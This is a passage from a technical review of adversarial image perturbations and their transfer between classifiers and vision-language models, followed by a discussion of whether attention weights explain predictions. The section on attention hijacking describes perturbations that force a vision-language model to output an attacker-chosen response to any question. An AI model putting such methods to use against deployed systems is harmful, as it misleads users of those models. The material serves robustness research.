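| Inception-ResNet-v2, adversarially trained (ensemble) | 20.35 | 70.70 | 50.4 | 63.2 |
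| ResNeXt-101, feature denoising | 32.20 | 35.40 | 3.2 | 4.7 |

Added error can be misleading when networks differ in clean accuracy. NASNet-Large has a higher added error than VGG16 only because it had more accuracy to lose. It still classifies 14% of the attacked images correctly, while VGG16 gets almost none right. The share of accuracy lost gives a better comparison.

By that measure, the 12 undefended networks other than VGG19 lost 81% to 99.8% of their accuracy, a strong result for images made on a single network. Five of the adversarially trained networks lost 63% to 77%, and the feature-denoising ResNeXt lost 5%. The images are therefore "universal" only in the sense that they fool most of the convolutional networks in this test. The ResNeXt is a clear exception, and none of the 19 networks was a transformer.

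It is unclear how much of this success comes from attacking attention, because VGG19 was already an excellent surrogate and SI also helps attacks that use ordinary losses. Without SI, PGD perturbations from VGG19 caused an error rate of 63.9% on NASNet-Large, compared with 74.2% for AoA perturbations. Comparing DAmageNet with a second dataset made on VGG19 with SI and an ordinary loss would show what the attention loss adds.

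Chen's bachelor's thesis, *Semantic-Based Adversarial Attack and Its Transferability*, describes two more datasets. The first has 96,020 images from a version of AoA that also queries black-box models. This improved transfer with smaller perturbations, but a network queried while the images were being made is no longer an unseen target. The second has 10,000 images for object detectors, made by suppressing a relevance map adapted to networks with many outputs. In tests, this attack reduced the detection scores of seven black-box detectors by nearly half.

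### What a fixed set of images can test

A fixed dataset gives every network the same test with almost no extra work. It also avoids a common problem in testing defences, which is that some make the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the network's weaknesses. An attack computed on the defended network then fails, but images computed in advance on VGG19 don't depend on that network's gradient.

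But a good score doesn't show that a network is robust. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) points out that success in transfer depends strongly on how similar the surrogate and target are. A network whose weaknesses differ from the surrogate's will look robust even if a direct attack could easily fool it. The ResNeXt's result on DAmageNet shows that it resists these 50,000 images, but not how it would do against an attacker who had access to it and accounted for its denoising blocks.

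A fixed dataset also loses its value as a test once developers train on it. Chen and colleagues offer DAmageNet for both robustness testing and adversarial training, but a network trained on these images may learn to handle only the attack that produced them. This is plausible because Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found, in *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*, that images from different attacks are easy to tell apart by their visual features alone, and that a defence can overfit the attacks used to develop it.

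The perturbation size is also fixed. DAmageNet caps changes at 25.5 grey levels, about three times the cap of 8 used to test NAMEA, the attack on unattended regions. The two are closer in total distortion, because DAmageNet's root-mean-square change averages 7.23 and an attack with a cap of 8 can reach 8. The looser cap allows a more uneven perturbation, with large changes to a few pixels, so a network's DAmageNet score doesn't measure its robustness at 8/255.

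Attacks transfer between models much more often when the perturbation budget is larger. In *A Unified Framework for Stealthy Adversarial Generation via Latent Optimization* (2025), a conventional attack computed on ResNet-50 fooled DenseNet-121 on 5.23% of images at 4/255, 15.35% at 8/255 and 43.38% at 16/255. The similarity of the attacked images to the originals (SSIM) fell from 0.86 to 0.60 over the same range. A single fixed dataset can't show how a network's accuracy changes as the budget grows.

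### How rankings change under equal settings

New attacks often look better than old ones because they use more computation. Zhao and colleagues tested 23 attacks against 11 defences and found that several recent attacks, including SI, average the gradient over many altered copies of the image, although their original papers compared them with older attacks that used one copy. When every attack of this kind used the same number of copies, the oldest, random resizing (DI), beat all the later ones. By their count, only about half of the comparisons in earlier work were fair.

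Using extra copies can raise an attack's success rate. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, random resizing had an average success rate of 49.6%, and a variant that averages over several resized copies reached 68.1%. SI, which also uses several copies, reached 47.9%. SI was the best addition to AoA in the tests by Chen and colleagues, but it is a weak attack by current standards. AoA's lead might shrink with a stronger addition, as it did with MI-DI.

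The next table gives results from the same benchmark for some attacks that use attention or critical regions. The figures are average success rates, in per cent, over eight standard models, including ResNet-50 itself, and five defences.

| Attack | Role of attention or critical regions | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Small steps (I-FGSM) | None | 27.7 |
| Attention term (Wu and colleagues) | Grad-CAM maps in the loss | 28.0 |
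| Alignment network (ANA) | Surrogate adjusted to focus on critical regions | 38.2 |
| Momentum (MI-FGSM) | None | 38.3 |
| Learned mask (LPM) | Hides regions specific to the surrogate | 39.7 |
| Several resized copies (DEM) | None | 68.1 |
| Surrogate fine-tuned to match the data distribution (DRA) | None | 86.4 |
| Random operators and perturbations (OPS) | None | 91.2 |

(The benchmark prints an average of 22.7% for the attention term, but its results for the 13 models average 28.0%.)

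None of the three attacks that use attention or critical regions does much better than the simple attack next to it in the table. ANA uses momentum by default and does no better than momentum alone. The best attacks in the benchmark change the surrogate or vary its inputs, without using an attention map. They may also compute many more gradients, so the table doesn't prove that attention is useless. But attackers can gain far more from these methods than from attention, so a new attention loss should be tested in combination with them.

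The Everywhere attack, which spreads the target class over many regions, did better in the benchmark's targeted tests. Its average success rate was 41.3%, the highest of the four input-transformation methods designed for targeted attacks. Wang and colleagues attribute this to broader coverage of attention regions. But L2T, which learns which image transformations to combine and was designed for untargeted attacks, reached 56.6% without an attention map. Broad coverage is therefore one way to improve targeted transfer, but apparently not the most effective. The Everywhere attack succeeded at most 2.1% of the time against four of the five defences.

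Rankings also depend on the targets. Averaging over small shifts of the image (TIM) succeeds much less often than random resizing against Swin, a transformer (19.0% versus 45.3%). The order reverses against DiffPure, a defence that tries to remove the perturbation from the image, where TIM succeeds 32.3% of the time and resizing 19.9%. An average over many targets hides such reversals, and it depends on how many targets of each kind the benchmark includes.

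One attack uses ViT to perturb images by activating uncertain attention and disrupting sensitive tokens. It fooled the convolutional network VGG-16 on 87.0% of images, but the transformers PiT, Visformer and Swin on only 8.4% to 15.7%. If it exploited a weakness in attention that transformers share, it should fool them more often than VGG-16. Its average of 47.3% was the lowest of the ten attacks designed for transformers. An attack that ignores the gradient through the attention weights and perturbs random subsets of patches averaged 53.6%. A faulty reimplementation could explain the odd results, so they are only weak evidence about attention.

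Other benchmarks cover more combinations. TA-Bench, introduced in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023), includes more than 30 attacks and shows which input transformations and optimisers work well together. Researchers need this information to choose a strong attack before adding an attention loss to it. Zhao and colleagues did not include AoA in the 23 attacks they tested, so their results can't confirm or refute the gains originally reported for it.

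### Controls for a fair test

To show that attention itself makes an attack transfer better, an experiment has to rule out several simpler explanations. The evaluation guidelines and the failures described above suggest these controls:

- Give every attack the same distortion, and test more than one budget. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) recommends untargeted attacks at 4/255 as the main test, because larger changes may fool a model just by damaging the image. It adds targeted attacks at 16/255, since at 4/255 almost all targeted attacks fail.
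- Measure visibility in several ways. Zhao and colleagues found that almost all transfer attacks are more visible than PGD under the same cap, so an equal cap doesn't make two attacks equally hard to notice.
- Match computation by counting gradients, including those needed to make the map. Zhao and colleagues also recommend plotting transfer against the number of steps, because some attacks get worse if they run too long and others haven't finished after ten steps.
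- Tune the baselines as carefully as the new attack. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022), a study of commercial vision services, warns that its conclusions hold only for the settings it chose. For example, it set the margin in the CW loss to zero to match other attacks, although a larger margin might suit an attacker better.
- Remove the map and keep everything else. For AoA, this means using the log-ratio of class probabilities from the previous section as the loss, with the same steps, cross-entropy term and stopping rule.
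- Replace the real map with a shuffled one and an inverted one, as Shirian and Vadaei did.
- Score all the attacks on the same images, chosen because every model in the comparison classifies them correctly before the attack. This removes the ordinary mistakes that probably inflate AoA's transfer rates.
- Include targets unrelated to the surrogate, such as transformers when the surrogate is convolutional.

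Shuffled maps are a good control for attacks that use a map to decide where to perturb. They don't work for AoA's main loss, which sums the values in each map, because shuffling doesn't change the sum. In the toy image, the cat map has values of 6, 2, 0 and 0. Moving the 6 from the face to the wall still gives a sum of 8, so the loss and its gradient stay the same. The location of the relevance affects this loss only indirectly, through how evidence for different classes cancels inside the network. Removing the map is therefore a more informative test for this loss.

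The distract loss compares the shape of the current attention map with that of the original. A control could shuffle only the original map, so the attack would push the current map away from a meaningless pattern. If this control transferred as well as the real attack, moving attention away from the object couldn't explain the gain.

Tests across unrelated architectures also need to separate the effects of architecture and training. The feature-denoising ResNeXt differs from the other networks in DAmageNet's test in both respects, so its resistance could come from its denoising blocks, its adversarial training or the combination. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* addresses this by testing transfer between robust and ordinary models with the same architecture. A similar test for AoA would attack the same ResNeXt with and without adversarial training, and with and without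 the denoising blocks.

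## Can one fixed perturbation disrupt attention on any image?

One fixed perturbation can make a vision-language model give wrong answers about almost any photograph if the attacker computes it on the model's own vision encoder, the network that turns the image into tokens. It works much less often on models with other encoders. The strongest of these attacks targets value vectors rather than attention weights, so the disrupted attention may be a side effect.

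### What counts as success

Under the condition that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues set for classifiers, a single small perturbation must change the label of nearly every natural image. A vision-language model writes free text instead of choosing a label. Kim, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Doubly-Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, therefore count a success when the answers before and after the attack are too dissimilar:

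$$\mathrm{Sim}\big(f(x+\delta,p),\,f(x,p)\big) < \tau$$

Here $f$ is the model, $x$ the image, $p$ the question and $\tau$ a threshold. The perturbation $\delta$ has to work for many images and questions. Its fooling rate is the share of cases that meet the condition, and it should be measured on images that the attacker didn't use to make $\delta$. Harder tests also change the dataset, the task or the model. *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the attacker no access to any of the three during training.

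Fooling rates need a baseline, because a model can answer the same question about the same image differently each time. When Kim and colleagues asked MiniGPT-4 twice to name the main object in an unaltered image, 42.5% of the answer pairs differed enough to count as successful attacks.

A changed answer is also a much weaker result than an answer the attacker chose. *VisInject* (2026) measured both on 6,615 pairs of clean and attacked responses. The attack changed at least 99% of the answers on every transformer-style model, but it rarely put the attacker's content in them.

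### Values or attention weights?

An attacker can try to disrupt either the attention weights in a vision encoder or the value vectors that those weights combine. To compare the two, Kim and colleagues divided the encoder's layers into early, middle and late thirds, and computed perturbations that changed either the weights or the values in each third as much as possible.

The current version of their paper calls the resulting attack VEV-UAP. For a set of layers $L$ and training images $\mathcal{X}$, it looks for

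$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \frac{1}{|\mathcal{X}|\,|L|} \sum_{x \in \mathcal{X}} \sum_{l \in L} d\big(V_l(x),\, V_l(x+\delta)\big)$$

where $V_l(x)$ holds the value vectors in layer $l$ and $d$ is the cosine distance, which measures how far a vector's direction has changed. The cap is 16/255. The attack uses 200,000 ImageNet training images, but no labels, no questions and no access to the language model.

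The table gives success rates in per cent on two tasks: naming the main object in a photograph, and answering multiple-choice questions from the ScienceQA benchmark.

| Layers and target | Naming, LLaVA-1.5 | Naming, InstructBLIP | ScienceQA, LLaVA-1.5 | ScienceQA, InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early, weights | 65.8 | 45.1 | 32.2 | 49.8 |
| Early, values | 65.5 | 62.7 | 32.1 | 50.5 |
| Middle, weights | 88.3 | 67.5 | 33.9 | 49.5 |
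| Middle, values | 93.6 | 93.7 | 98.2 | 54.9 |
| Middle, both | 91.6 | 87.9 | 33.6 | 53.4 |
| Late, weights | 29.7 | 20.4 | 29.3 | 46.9 |
| Late, values | 36.2 | 66.4 | 29.1 | 52.5 |
| All, weights | 31.0 | 18.4 | 30.7 | 47.3 |
| All, values | 21.8 | 40.5 | 28.0 | 50.3 |

The values of the middle layers are the best target in every column. But for naming objects on LLaVA-1.5, the choice of layer matters far more than the choice between weights and values. Moving from the middle layers to the late ones weakens either attack by more than 57 points, while switching from values to weights in the middle layers weakens the attack by 5.

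The 64-point lead for values on ScienceQA depends on the distance measure as well as on the target. When Kim and colleagues measured the change in the values by mean squared error instead of cosine distance, the attack still succeeded on 93.8% of images in the naming task, but its ScienceQA success rate fell to 33.8%, about the same as for weights. The ScienceQA success rates also appear to be plain error rates, and LLaVA-1.5 gets 26.6% of the questions wrong without an attack.

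An error rate of 98.2% is also far higher than guessing among a few options would give. Kim and colleagues report that the attacked LLaVA models often produce repetitive or meaningless phrases, so the errors probably come more from the model failing to produce coherent language than from it misreading the image. InstructBLIP gets 45.7% of the questions wrong without an attack, and no version of the attack raises its error rate by more than about 9 percentage points.

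Each figure also comes from a single perturbation. Testing it on more images gives a more precise estimate of its fooling rate, but doesn't show how much that rate would change if the attacker trained a new one. This matters most for the smaller gaps, such as the 5-point gap on LLaVA-1.5.

### What this implies about attacking attention weights

Attacking attention weights can work, since changing them in the middle layers altered 88.3% of LLaVA-1.5's answers in the naming task. But in these tests, attacking weights and values together was less effective than attacking values alone in all four columns.

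Part of the weakness may come from the saturated softmax that Lovisotto and colleagues described. Kim and colleagues also attacked the queries and keys, which come before the softmax. Attacking the values worked clearly better on LLaVA-1.5, but barely better on InstructBLIP. On InstructBLIP, targeting the queries and keys therefore closes most of the gap between attacking the attention pattern and attacking the values.

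The experiment also can't fully separate the components, because a layer computes its queries, keys and values from the same tokens, and the attacker can change them only by changing the image. A perturbation that changes the values must change the tokens, which usually changes the attention weights too. The table therefore compares the attacker's objectives but doesn't show which component caused the wrong answers.

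A more direct test would be to run the model on the attacked image with the attention weights from the clean image. If the answers stayed wrong, the altered weights couldn't be necessary for the failure. Replacing the values instead would test whether the failure depends on them.

### One encoder, several language models

In the main experiments, Kim and colleagues applied each perturbation to 5,000 ImageNet validation images, none used in training. The table gives success rates, in per cent, on the task of naming the main object. "No attack" compares two answers to the same clean image. The rival attacks push the encoder's final output away from the original image, the correct label or both.

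| Model | Vision encoder | No attack | Best rival | VEV-UAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | CLIP, 336-pixel input | 9.4 | 29.9 | 96.1 |
| LLaVA | CLIP, 224-pixel input | 22.1 | 67.9 | 97.5 |
| InstructBLIP | EVA-CLIP | 3.5 | 62.9 | 94.1 |
| MiniGPT-4 | EVA-CLIP | 42.5 | 79.2 | 89.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Its own transformer | 20.4 | 78.8 | 96.4 |

The same perturbation fools both InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4, which share an encoder but use different language models (Vicuna-13B and Llama 2). MiniGPT-4's high baseline makes its 89.9% result hard to interpret, but a second measure confirms that the attack works. The correct label was the closest match to MiniGPT-4's answer for 21.6% of clean images and 0.6% of attacked ones.

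This is a limited kind of transfer, because the attacker has full access to the encoder and both language models depend on its features. If those features are badly corrupted, neither model can recover what was in the photograph.

The perturbations also work on new tasks, but their effect varies widely between models. On VQAv2, a benchmark of questions about photographs, they cut LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 80.0% to 0.3%, and that of another LLaVA model with the same encoder from 56.6% to 2.1%. Many of the questions need only a yes or no, so accuracy this low again suggests that the models had stopped giving usable answers. Targeting the middle-layer values cut Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy from 78.8% to 42.8%, only about 3 points below the 45.7% reached by attacking its encoder's final output.

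Light JPEG compression weakened the perturbation on every model. Its success rate on LLaVA-1.5 fell from 96.1% to 49.3%, while on Qwen2.5-VL it fell only to 88.5%.

Kim and colleagues computed a separate perturbation for each encoder, and the patterns look quite different. They didn't test whether a perturbation made on one encoder works on another.

### What happens when the encoder changes

Two attacks from 2024 test this on models that match photographs with captions. Both cap the perturbation at 12/255, and neither includes the target model's attention in its loss.

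*Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Vision-Language Pre-trained Models* (Zhang, Huang and Bai, 2024) introduces ETU, which pushes the surrogate's representation of the perturbed image away from those of the original image and its caption. To help the perturbation transfer, ETU also enlarges random crops of it to full size and trains each crop to work on its own.

In *One Perturbation is Enough*, Fang, Kong and colleagues (2024) train a neural network to generate the perturbation. Their attack, C-PGC, pushes a photograph away from its own captions and towards captions of very different photographs. It also replaces one word in each caption with a fixed adversarial word. The generator contains attention layers, but they don't measure or target attention in the attacked model.

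The two papers differ in what they held out:

- **Images:** Zhang and colleagues made and tested their perturbations on the same Flickr30K test images, so those results don't show that ETU works on new photographs. Their tests on a second dataset, MSCOCO, do. Fang and colleagues kept training and test images separate throughout.
- **Tasks:** Zhang and colleagues reused a perturbation made for caption matching on two other tasks, writing captions and locating a described object. Fang and colleagues trained directly on the object-location dataset, which is an easier test for the attacker.
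- **Models:** Both papers computed perturbations on one model and tested them on others.

Fang and colleagues ran both attacks on six models. The next table gives the attacks' success rates, in per cent, when the models had to find the right caption for a Flickr30K photograph. An attack succeeds if the model correctly ranked a caption first before the attack but no longer ranks that caption first.

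| Surrogate | ETU on the surrogate | ETU on five others | C-PGC on the surrogate | C-PGC on five others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF | 78.0 | 24.8 | 90.1 | 45.0 |
| TCL | 90.5 | 23.6 | 94.9 | 40.2 |
| X-VLM | 93.2 | 19.6 | 93.3 | 37.7 |
| CLIP (transformer) | 84.1 | 24.2 | 88.9 | 31.4 |
| CLIP (convolutional) | 91.7 | 12.8 | 96.5 | 25.3 |
| BLIP | 59.5 | 21.5 | 71.8 | 35.3 |

ETU's average success rate falls from 83% on the surrogate to 21% on other models, and C-PGC's falls from 89% to 36%. The comparison favours C-PGC because it also alters the text. Fang and colleagues found that the number of words they changed had a particularly strong effect on transfer, so the replaced word could explain part of C-PGC's lead.

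The damage on other models is often slight. With ALBEF as the surrogate, C-PGC moved the right caption out of first place 45% of the time on the five other models, but out of the top ten only 17% of the time. On ALBEF itself, it moved the right caption out of the top ten 80.5% of the time.

Perturbations don't always transfer between models with the same image encoder architecture. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, ETU perturbations made on a CLIP vision transformer succeeded on 93.6% of MSCOCO images with that model, but on only 32.4% with ALBEF, whose image encoder has the same architecture but was trained differently. ALBEF also takes larger images, so resizing the perturbation may have weakened it. The same perturbations succeeded on 78.6% of images with a convolutional CLIP model. Similar training may therefore matter more for transfer than similar attention layers, although the convolutional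 model could simply be easier to fool.

Changing the dataset lowers the attack's success rate much less than changing the model. When Fang and colleagues computed the ALBEF perturbation on MSCOCO instead of Flickr30K, its success rate on Flickr30K fell from 90.1% to 88.1% against ALBEF and from 45.0% to 39.7% against the other five models.

The perturbations also carry over to other tasks, with smaller effects. ETU lowered ALBEF's accuracy in locating objects from 51.2% to 48.5%. It also reduced BLIP's CIDEr score, which measures how closely its captions agree with captions written by people, from 131.4 to 114.8. C-PGC perturbations made on ALBEF reduced BLIP's score from 133.3 to 92.5. A captioning model receives no caption for C-PGC to alter, so this drop comes from the image perturbation alone. That perturbation may be stronger than ETU's, but the two results come from different surrogates.

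### Why a changed heat map isn't an explanation

Zhang and colleagues show that the Grad-CAM maps for a few images change after the attack. They conclude that ETU significantly changes the target model's attention, and they cite this as further confirmation that the attack is effective.

A Grad-CAM map can change even if the model still detects the same object in the same place. In the earlier toy example, the map for "cat" was 6, 2, 0, 0. A fur filter counted for the class, and an outdoor-texture filter, with weight −1, counted against it. Suppose a fixed perturbation adds 2 to the texture filter's response everywhere. The map becomes 4, 0, 0, 0, as if the model had stopped attending to the cat's body, even though the fur filter's response is unchanged. The map changes because the perturbation adds evidence against "cat" across the whole image, and the map shows only the net result.

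VEV-UAP changes attention without targeting it. Its loss contains only value vectors in the vision encoder, yet Kim and colleagues found that attention inside the language model became blurred and misaligned. The altered attention may have contributed to the wrong answers, or it may be another result of the corrupted features.

To support a causal claim, Zhang and colleagues would need at least to measure how attention maps differ between successful and failed attacks over many images. Even a clear correlation would not show which caused which. An experiment that adds or removes control over attention while keeping everything else the same is much more informative.

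### One image, many questions

*Attention Hijacking* includes an experiment with perturbations that are universal across questions rather than images. Each perturbation is made for a single photograph and must produce the same chosen response whatever the user asks.

The study first compared attention in successful and failed attacks on one model, InternVL-2.5. When an ordinary attack kept working on a new question, response tokens continued to attend more to image tokens than to text tokens. This pattern did not hold when the attack failed. The proposed attack therefore adds a loss term that favors attention to the image over attention to the question.

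The tests use three types of question: the one used to make the perturbation, reworded versions of it, and unrelated questions from other images. An attack counts as a success only if the response matches the target character for character. Averaged over five target responses, PGD succeeded on InternVL-2.5 in 92.8% of cases with the original question, but only 34.1% with reworded questions and 3.5% with unrelated ones. The new attack succeeded in 97.8%, 97.1% and 95.7% of cases, respectively.

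These attacks differ in more than the attention term, so the ablation is more informative. It uses one target response on InternVL-2.5, and the table gives success rates in per cent.

| Version of the attack | Original question | Reworded | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 100 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| Trained without extra wordings of the question | 100 | 99.3 | 96.0 |
| Without shrinking step sizes | 90.0 | 86.7 | 74.7 |
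| Without the attention term | 100 | 90.7 | 14.0 |
| Attention term replaced by one that favours an even spread over the image | 100 | 70.6 | 20.0 |

Removing the attention term lowers the attack's success rate on unrelated questions by almost 86 points, but the attack still succeeds every time on the original question. This is strong evidence that the term makes the attack less dependent on the question. Training on extra wordings can't explain the gain, because PGD trained with them reached only 12.2% on unrelated questions.

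But not every loss that directs attention to the image has this effect. The alternative in the last row is meant to move all attention off the text and spread it evenly over the image. It did little better than using no attention term on unrelated questions, and 20 points worse on reworded ones. Either the loss failed to produce the intended pattern, or the pattern alone isn't enough. Reporting the attention each version achieved alongside its success rate would help separate these explanations.

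The benefit also varies between models. On unrelated questions, the full attack succeeded 67.4% of the time on LLaVA-1.5 and 66.2% on Qwen2.5-VL, compared with 23.8% and 1.6% for PGD. In all these tests, each perturbation was applied only to the photograph it was made for, so the results don't show whether an attention term would help a single perturbation work on new images.

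## Do attention weights show what a model relies on?

Attention weights are only a partial guide to what a model relies on. As noted earlier, a token with a large weight adds almost nothing to a layer's output if its value vector is close to zero. For one head and one query, the output is

$$y = \sum_j \alpha_j f(x_j)$$

where $\alpha_j$ is the weight on token $j$ and $f(x_j)$ is that token's value vector after the head's final linear step. Suppose a head puts most of its attention on the wall in the toy image (the numbers are invented):

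| Patch | Attention weight | Length of value vector | Weight times length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 0.15 | 4 | 0.60 |
| Body | 0.10 | 3 | 0.30 |
| Grass | 0.05 | 2 | 0.10 |
| Wall | 0.70 | 0.1 | 0.07 |

If the four vectors point in the same direction, the output has a length of 1.07, and the wall supplies about 7% of it despite having 70% of the weight.

The weight on the wall still affects the output. If the wall were removed and the other scores stayed the same, the remaining weights would grow by a factor of 1/0.3, and the length of the output would rise from 1.07 to 3.33. So a token can affect the output by taking weight that would otherwise go to other tokens, even when its own content is hardly used.

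*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi et al., 2020) measured attention weights and the lengths of the vectors they multiply in BERT, a text transformer, on 992 Wikipedia passages. Earlier work had found that BERT gives large attention weights to punctuation and to the separator token that marks the end of a passage. Kobayashi and colleagues found that these tokens contribute little, because their vectors are short where their weights are large. For the separator, the rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69.

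For ordinary words, the correlation between attention weight and vector length was only −0.06, so large weights don't tend to go with short vectors. Vector lengths also typically varied by only about 22% around the average for a head. The weights may therefore rank ordinary words reasonably well by contribution and be misleading mainly for a few special tokens.

Multiplying each attention weight by the length of its value vector still gives an imperfect measure of importance. Two long vectors can point in opposite directions and cancel, and later layers may not use what a head adds.

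### Three meanings of "matters"

A token can matter to a prediction in at least three ways, and different experiments measure different ones:

- **Used:** the token's content contributes to this prediction. Weight times value is a rough measure of this within one layer.
- **Necessary:** the prediction changes if the token is removed.
- **Sensitive:** the prediction changes if the token's pixels change slightly. This is what an attacker needs to know.

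Suppose a simple model adds up evidence from the four patches and outputs "cat" when the total is above 1. The evidence totals 5, and an attacker may change one patch by up to 16 grey levels.

| Patch | Evidence for "cat" | Total without the patch | Lowest total under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 3 | 2 | 4.2 |
| Body | 2 | 3 | 4.6 |
| Grass | 0 | 5 | 0.2 |
| Wall | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The model uses both the face and the body, but either is enough for it to answer "cat", so an attacker would have to remove both to change the answer. The grass contributes nothing and can be removed without changing the answer, yet it is the only patch where a small change makes the attack succeed. An attention map could accurately show what this model uses and still lead an attacker to change the wrong patch.

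### The dispute over text classifiers

The best-known argument about attention as an explanation concerns text models older than BERT. In these models, a recurrent encoder reads a text in both directions and produces a hidden state for each word. A single attention layer then averages the hidden states, and the model predicts from the average.

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) first compared the attention weights with two other measures of importance: the gradient of the output with respect to each word, and leave-one-out importance, which is the change in the output when a word is removed. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The table gives average correlations, with separate figures for each class in two-class tasks. The last column is for a simpler model whose encoder processes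 each word separately.

| Task | Attention and gradient, recurrent | Attention and leave-one-out, recurrent | Attention and gradient, no context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.30, 0.31 | 0.65, 0.66 |
| Hockey or baseball posts | 0.08, 0.13 | 0.05, 0.14 | 0.65, 0.66 |
| Diabetes in hospital notes | 0.47, 0.38 | 0.44, 0.38 | 0.68, 0.68 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

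The correlations are weak with a recurrent encoder and much stronger without one. Jain and Wallace suggest that the encoder weakens them because each hidden state can contain information from every word in the text. A heat map labels each hidden state with the word at its position, but the information may have come from other words.

Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed when they computed the gradients, so the gradients leave out any effect a word has by changing those weights. Leave-one-out importance includes that effect, but it correlates with attention about as weakly as the gradients do. On most tasks, the gradient and leave-one-out rankings agreed with each other considerably better than either agreed with attention.

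Their second experiment changed only the attention weights of a trained model. Shuffling these weights at random often had little effect on the output, even when one word had held a large share of the attention. They also searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01. In one negative film review, the original attention fell on "waste" and the alternative on "was", and the model made the same confident prediction with both.

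Mixing by the encoder could explain this too. In the extreme case where every hidden state is the same vector $h$, the attention layer outputs

$$\sum_j \alpha_j h = h$$

whatever the weights are. The more alike the hidden states, the less the weights can matter.

In *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks*, Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace (2019) found much the same on hospital records. They also tested whether the benefit of attention depends on the particular weights learned. Adding attention to a model that predicts whether a patient will be readmitted raised the area under the ROC curve from 0.63 to 0.71, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Replacing the trained model's attention weights with word scores from a simple linear model lowered the area only to 0.69. The model evidently needed some useful weighting, but not the exact one it had learned. The replacement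 scores also favoured informative words, so this doesn't mean any weighting would do.

### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the correlation results but reject the conclusion Jain and Wallace draw from altered weights. Jain and Wallace searched for new weights separately for each text and did not show that a single trained model would produce them. A text may also support a prediction in several ways, so a second explanation doesn't make the first one false.

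They also tested whether the tasks needed attention by training models with equal weights on every word. On the hockey and baseball posts, this lowered the F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) only from 0.942 to 0.934, so shuffling the weights on a task like that is unlikely to do much damage. On the diabetes task, the drop was larger, from 0.775 to 0.706.

Wiegreffe and Pinter tested whether a real model could produce alternative weights by training complete models to copy the original predictions with different attention weights. On all four tasks they tried, the F1 scores stayed within 0.01 of the originals, while the average difference in attention reached 0.41 to 0.51 on a scale with a maximum of 0.69. But moving attention as far as the separate searches had required larger changes in the predictions.

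Finally, they tested whether the weights are useful outside the model that produced them. They had a simple network that processes each word without context average the words using weights from different sources. The table gives F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews (SST) | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
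| Original recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Model trained to attend elsewhere | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights beat equal weights on every task, so they mark informative words. The gain on SST is tiny, and the diabetes result is the most convincing. The result in the last row is partly expected, because a model trained to avoid the words that the original model attended to will tend to avoid the informative ones.

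### Removing what the model attends to

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, directly tested whether particular attention weights are necessary for a classifier's decision. They set some weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to one, and checked whether the decision changed. They used four datasets of reviews and questions, with five or ten possible labels.

Removing the most-attended item usually changed the output more than removing a random one. But in models that attend to sentences, neither removal changed the decision for 84% to 90% of documents. The evidence for a label is probably spread over several sentences, much as either the face or the body is enough in the toy example.

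They then removed items one after another until the decision changed. A good ranking should change it with few removals. Ranking by attention often took fewer removals than a random order, but often more than ranking by the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight. In all 16 models with an encoder that mixes words, the documents where the gradient ranking took fewer removals outnumbered those where the attention ranking did by at least 1.6 to 1.

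The gradient ranking has an advantage that follows from the arithmetic at the start of this section. If $d$ is the decision score, $h_j$ the vector that attention averages and $y$ the result, then

$$\frac{\partial d}{\partial \alpha_j} = \nabla_y d \cdot h_j$$

The gradient measures how far each vector points in the direction that affects the decision, which the attention weight leaves out. Multiplying the gradient by the weight approximates the item's contribution, and this product often did slightly better than the gradient alone. In models without an encoder, attention alone did about as well as the gradient or better.

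Three conclusions still hold after the dispute. In recurrent classifiers, attention ranks words differently from gradients and leave-one-out tests. Very different weights can produce the same prediction, even in a properly trained model. The learned weights aren't arbitrary, since they beat random rankings and help a simpler model. This last result contradicts the broader claim that attention explains nothing.

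*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) describes later work that found little agreement among a range of importance measures. Low agreement between attention and one of these measures therefore does not prove that attention is the faulty measure.

What attention weights show also depends on the task. *Attention, please! A survey of Neural Attention Models in Deep Learning* (2021) reports that attention weights were essential for explaining models that compare two texts. This fits one of Jain and Wallace's own results. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that shuffling the weights had much more effect on the questions about CNN articles. The weights were therefore necessary on that task, even though they correlated only weakly with gradients and so were a poor guide to sensitivity.

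Nearly all of this evidence comes from models with one or two attention layers on top of an encoder. A transformer has many attention layers, and each one mixes information between tokens further, so the concern about labelling hidden states applies at least as much to transformers.

### Attention sinks

In multimodal models, some of the image tokens that receive the most attention have almost no influence on the answer. Language models similarly attend heavily to tokens with little meaning, called attention sinks, such as the one at the start of every text.

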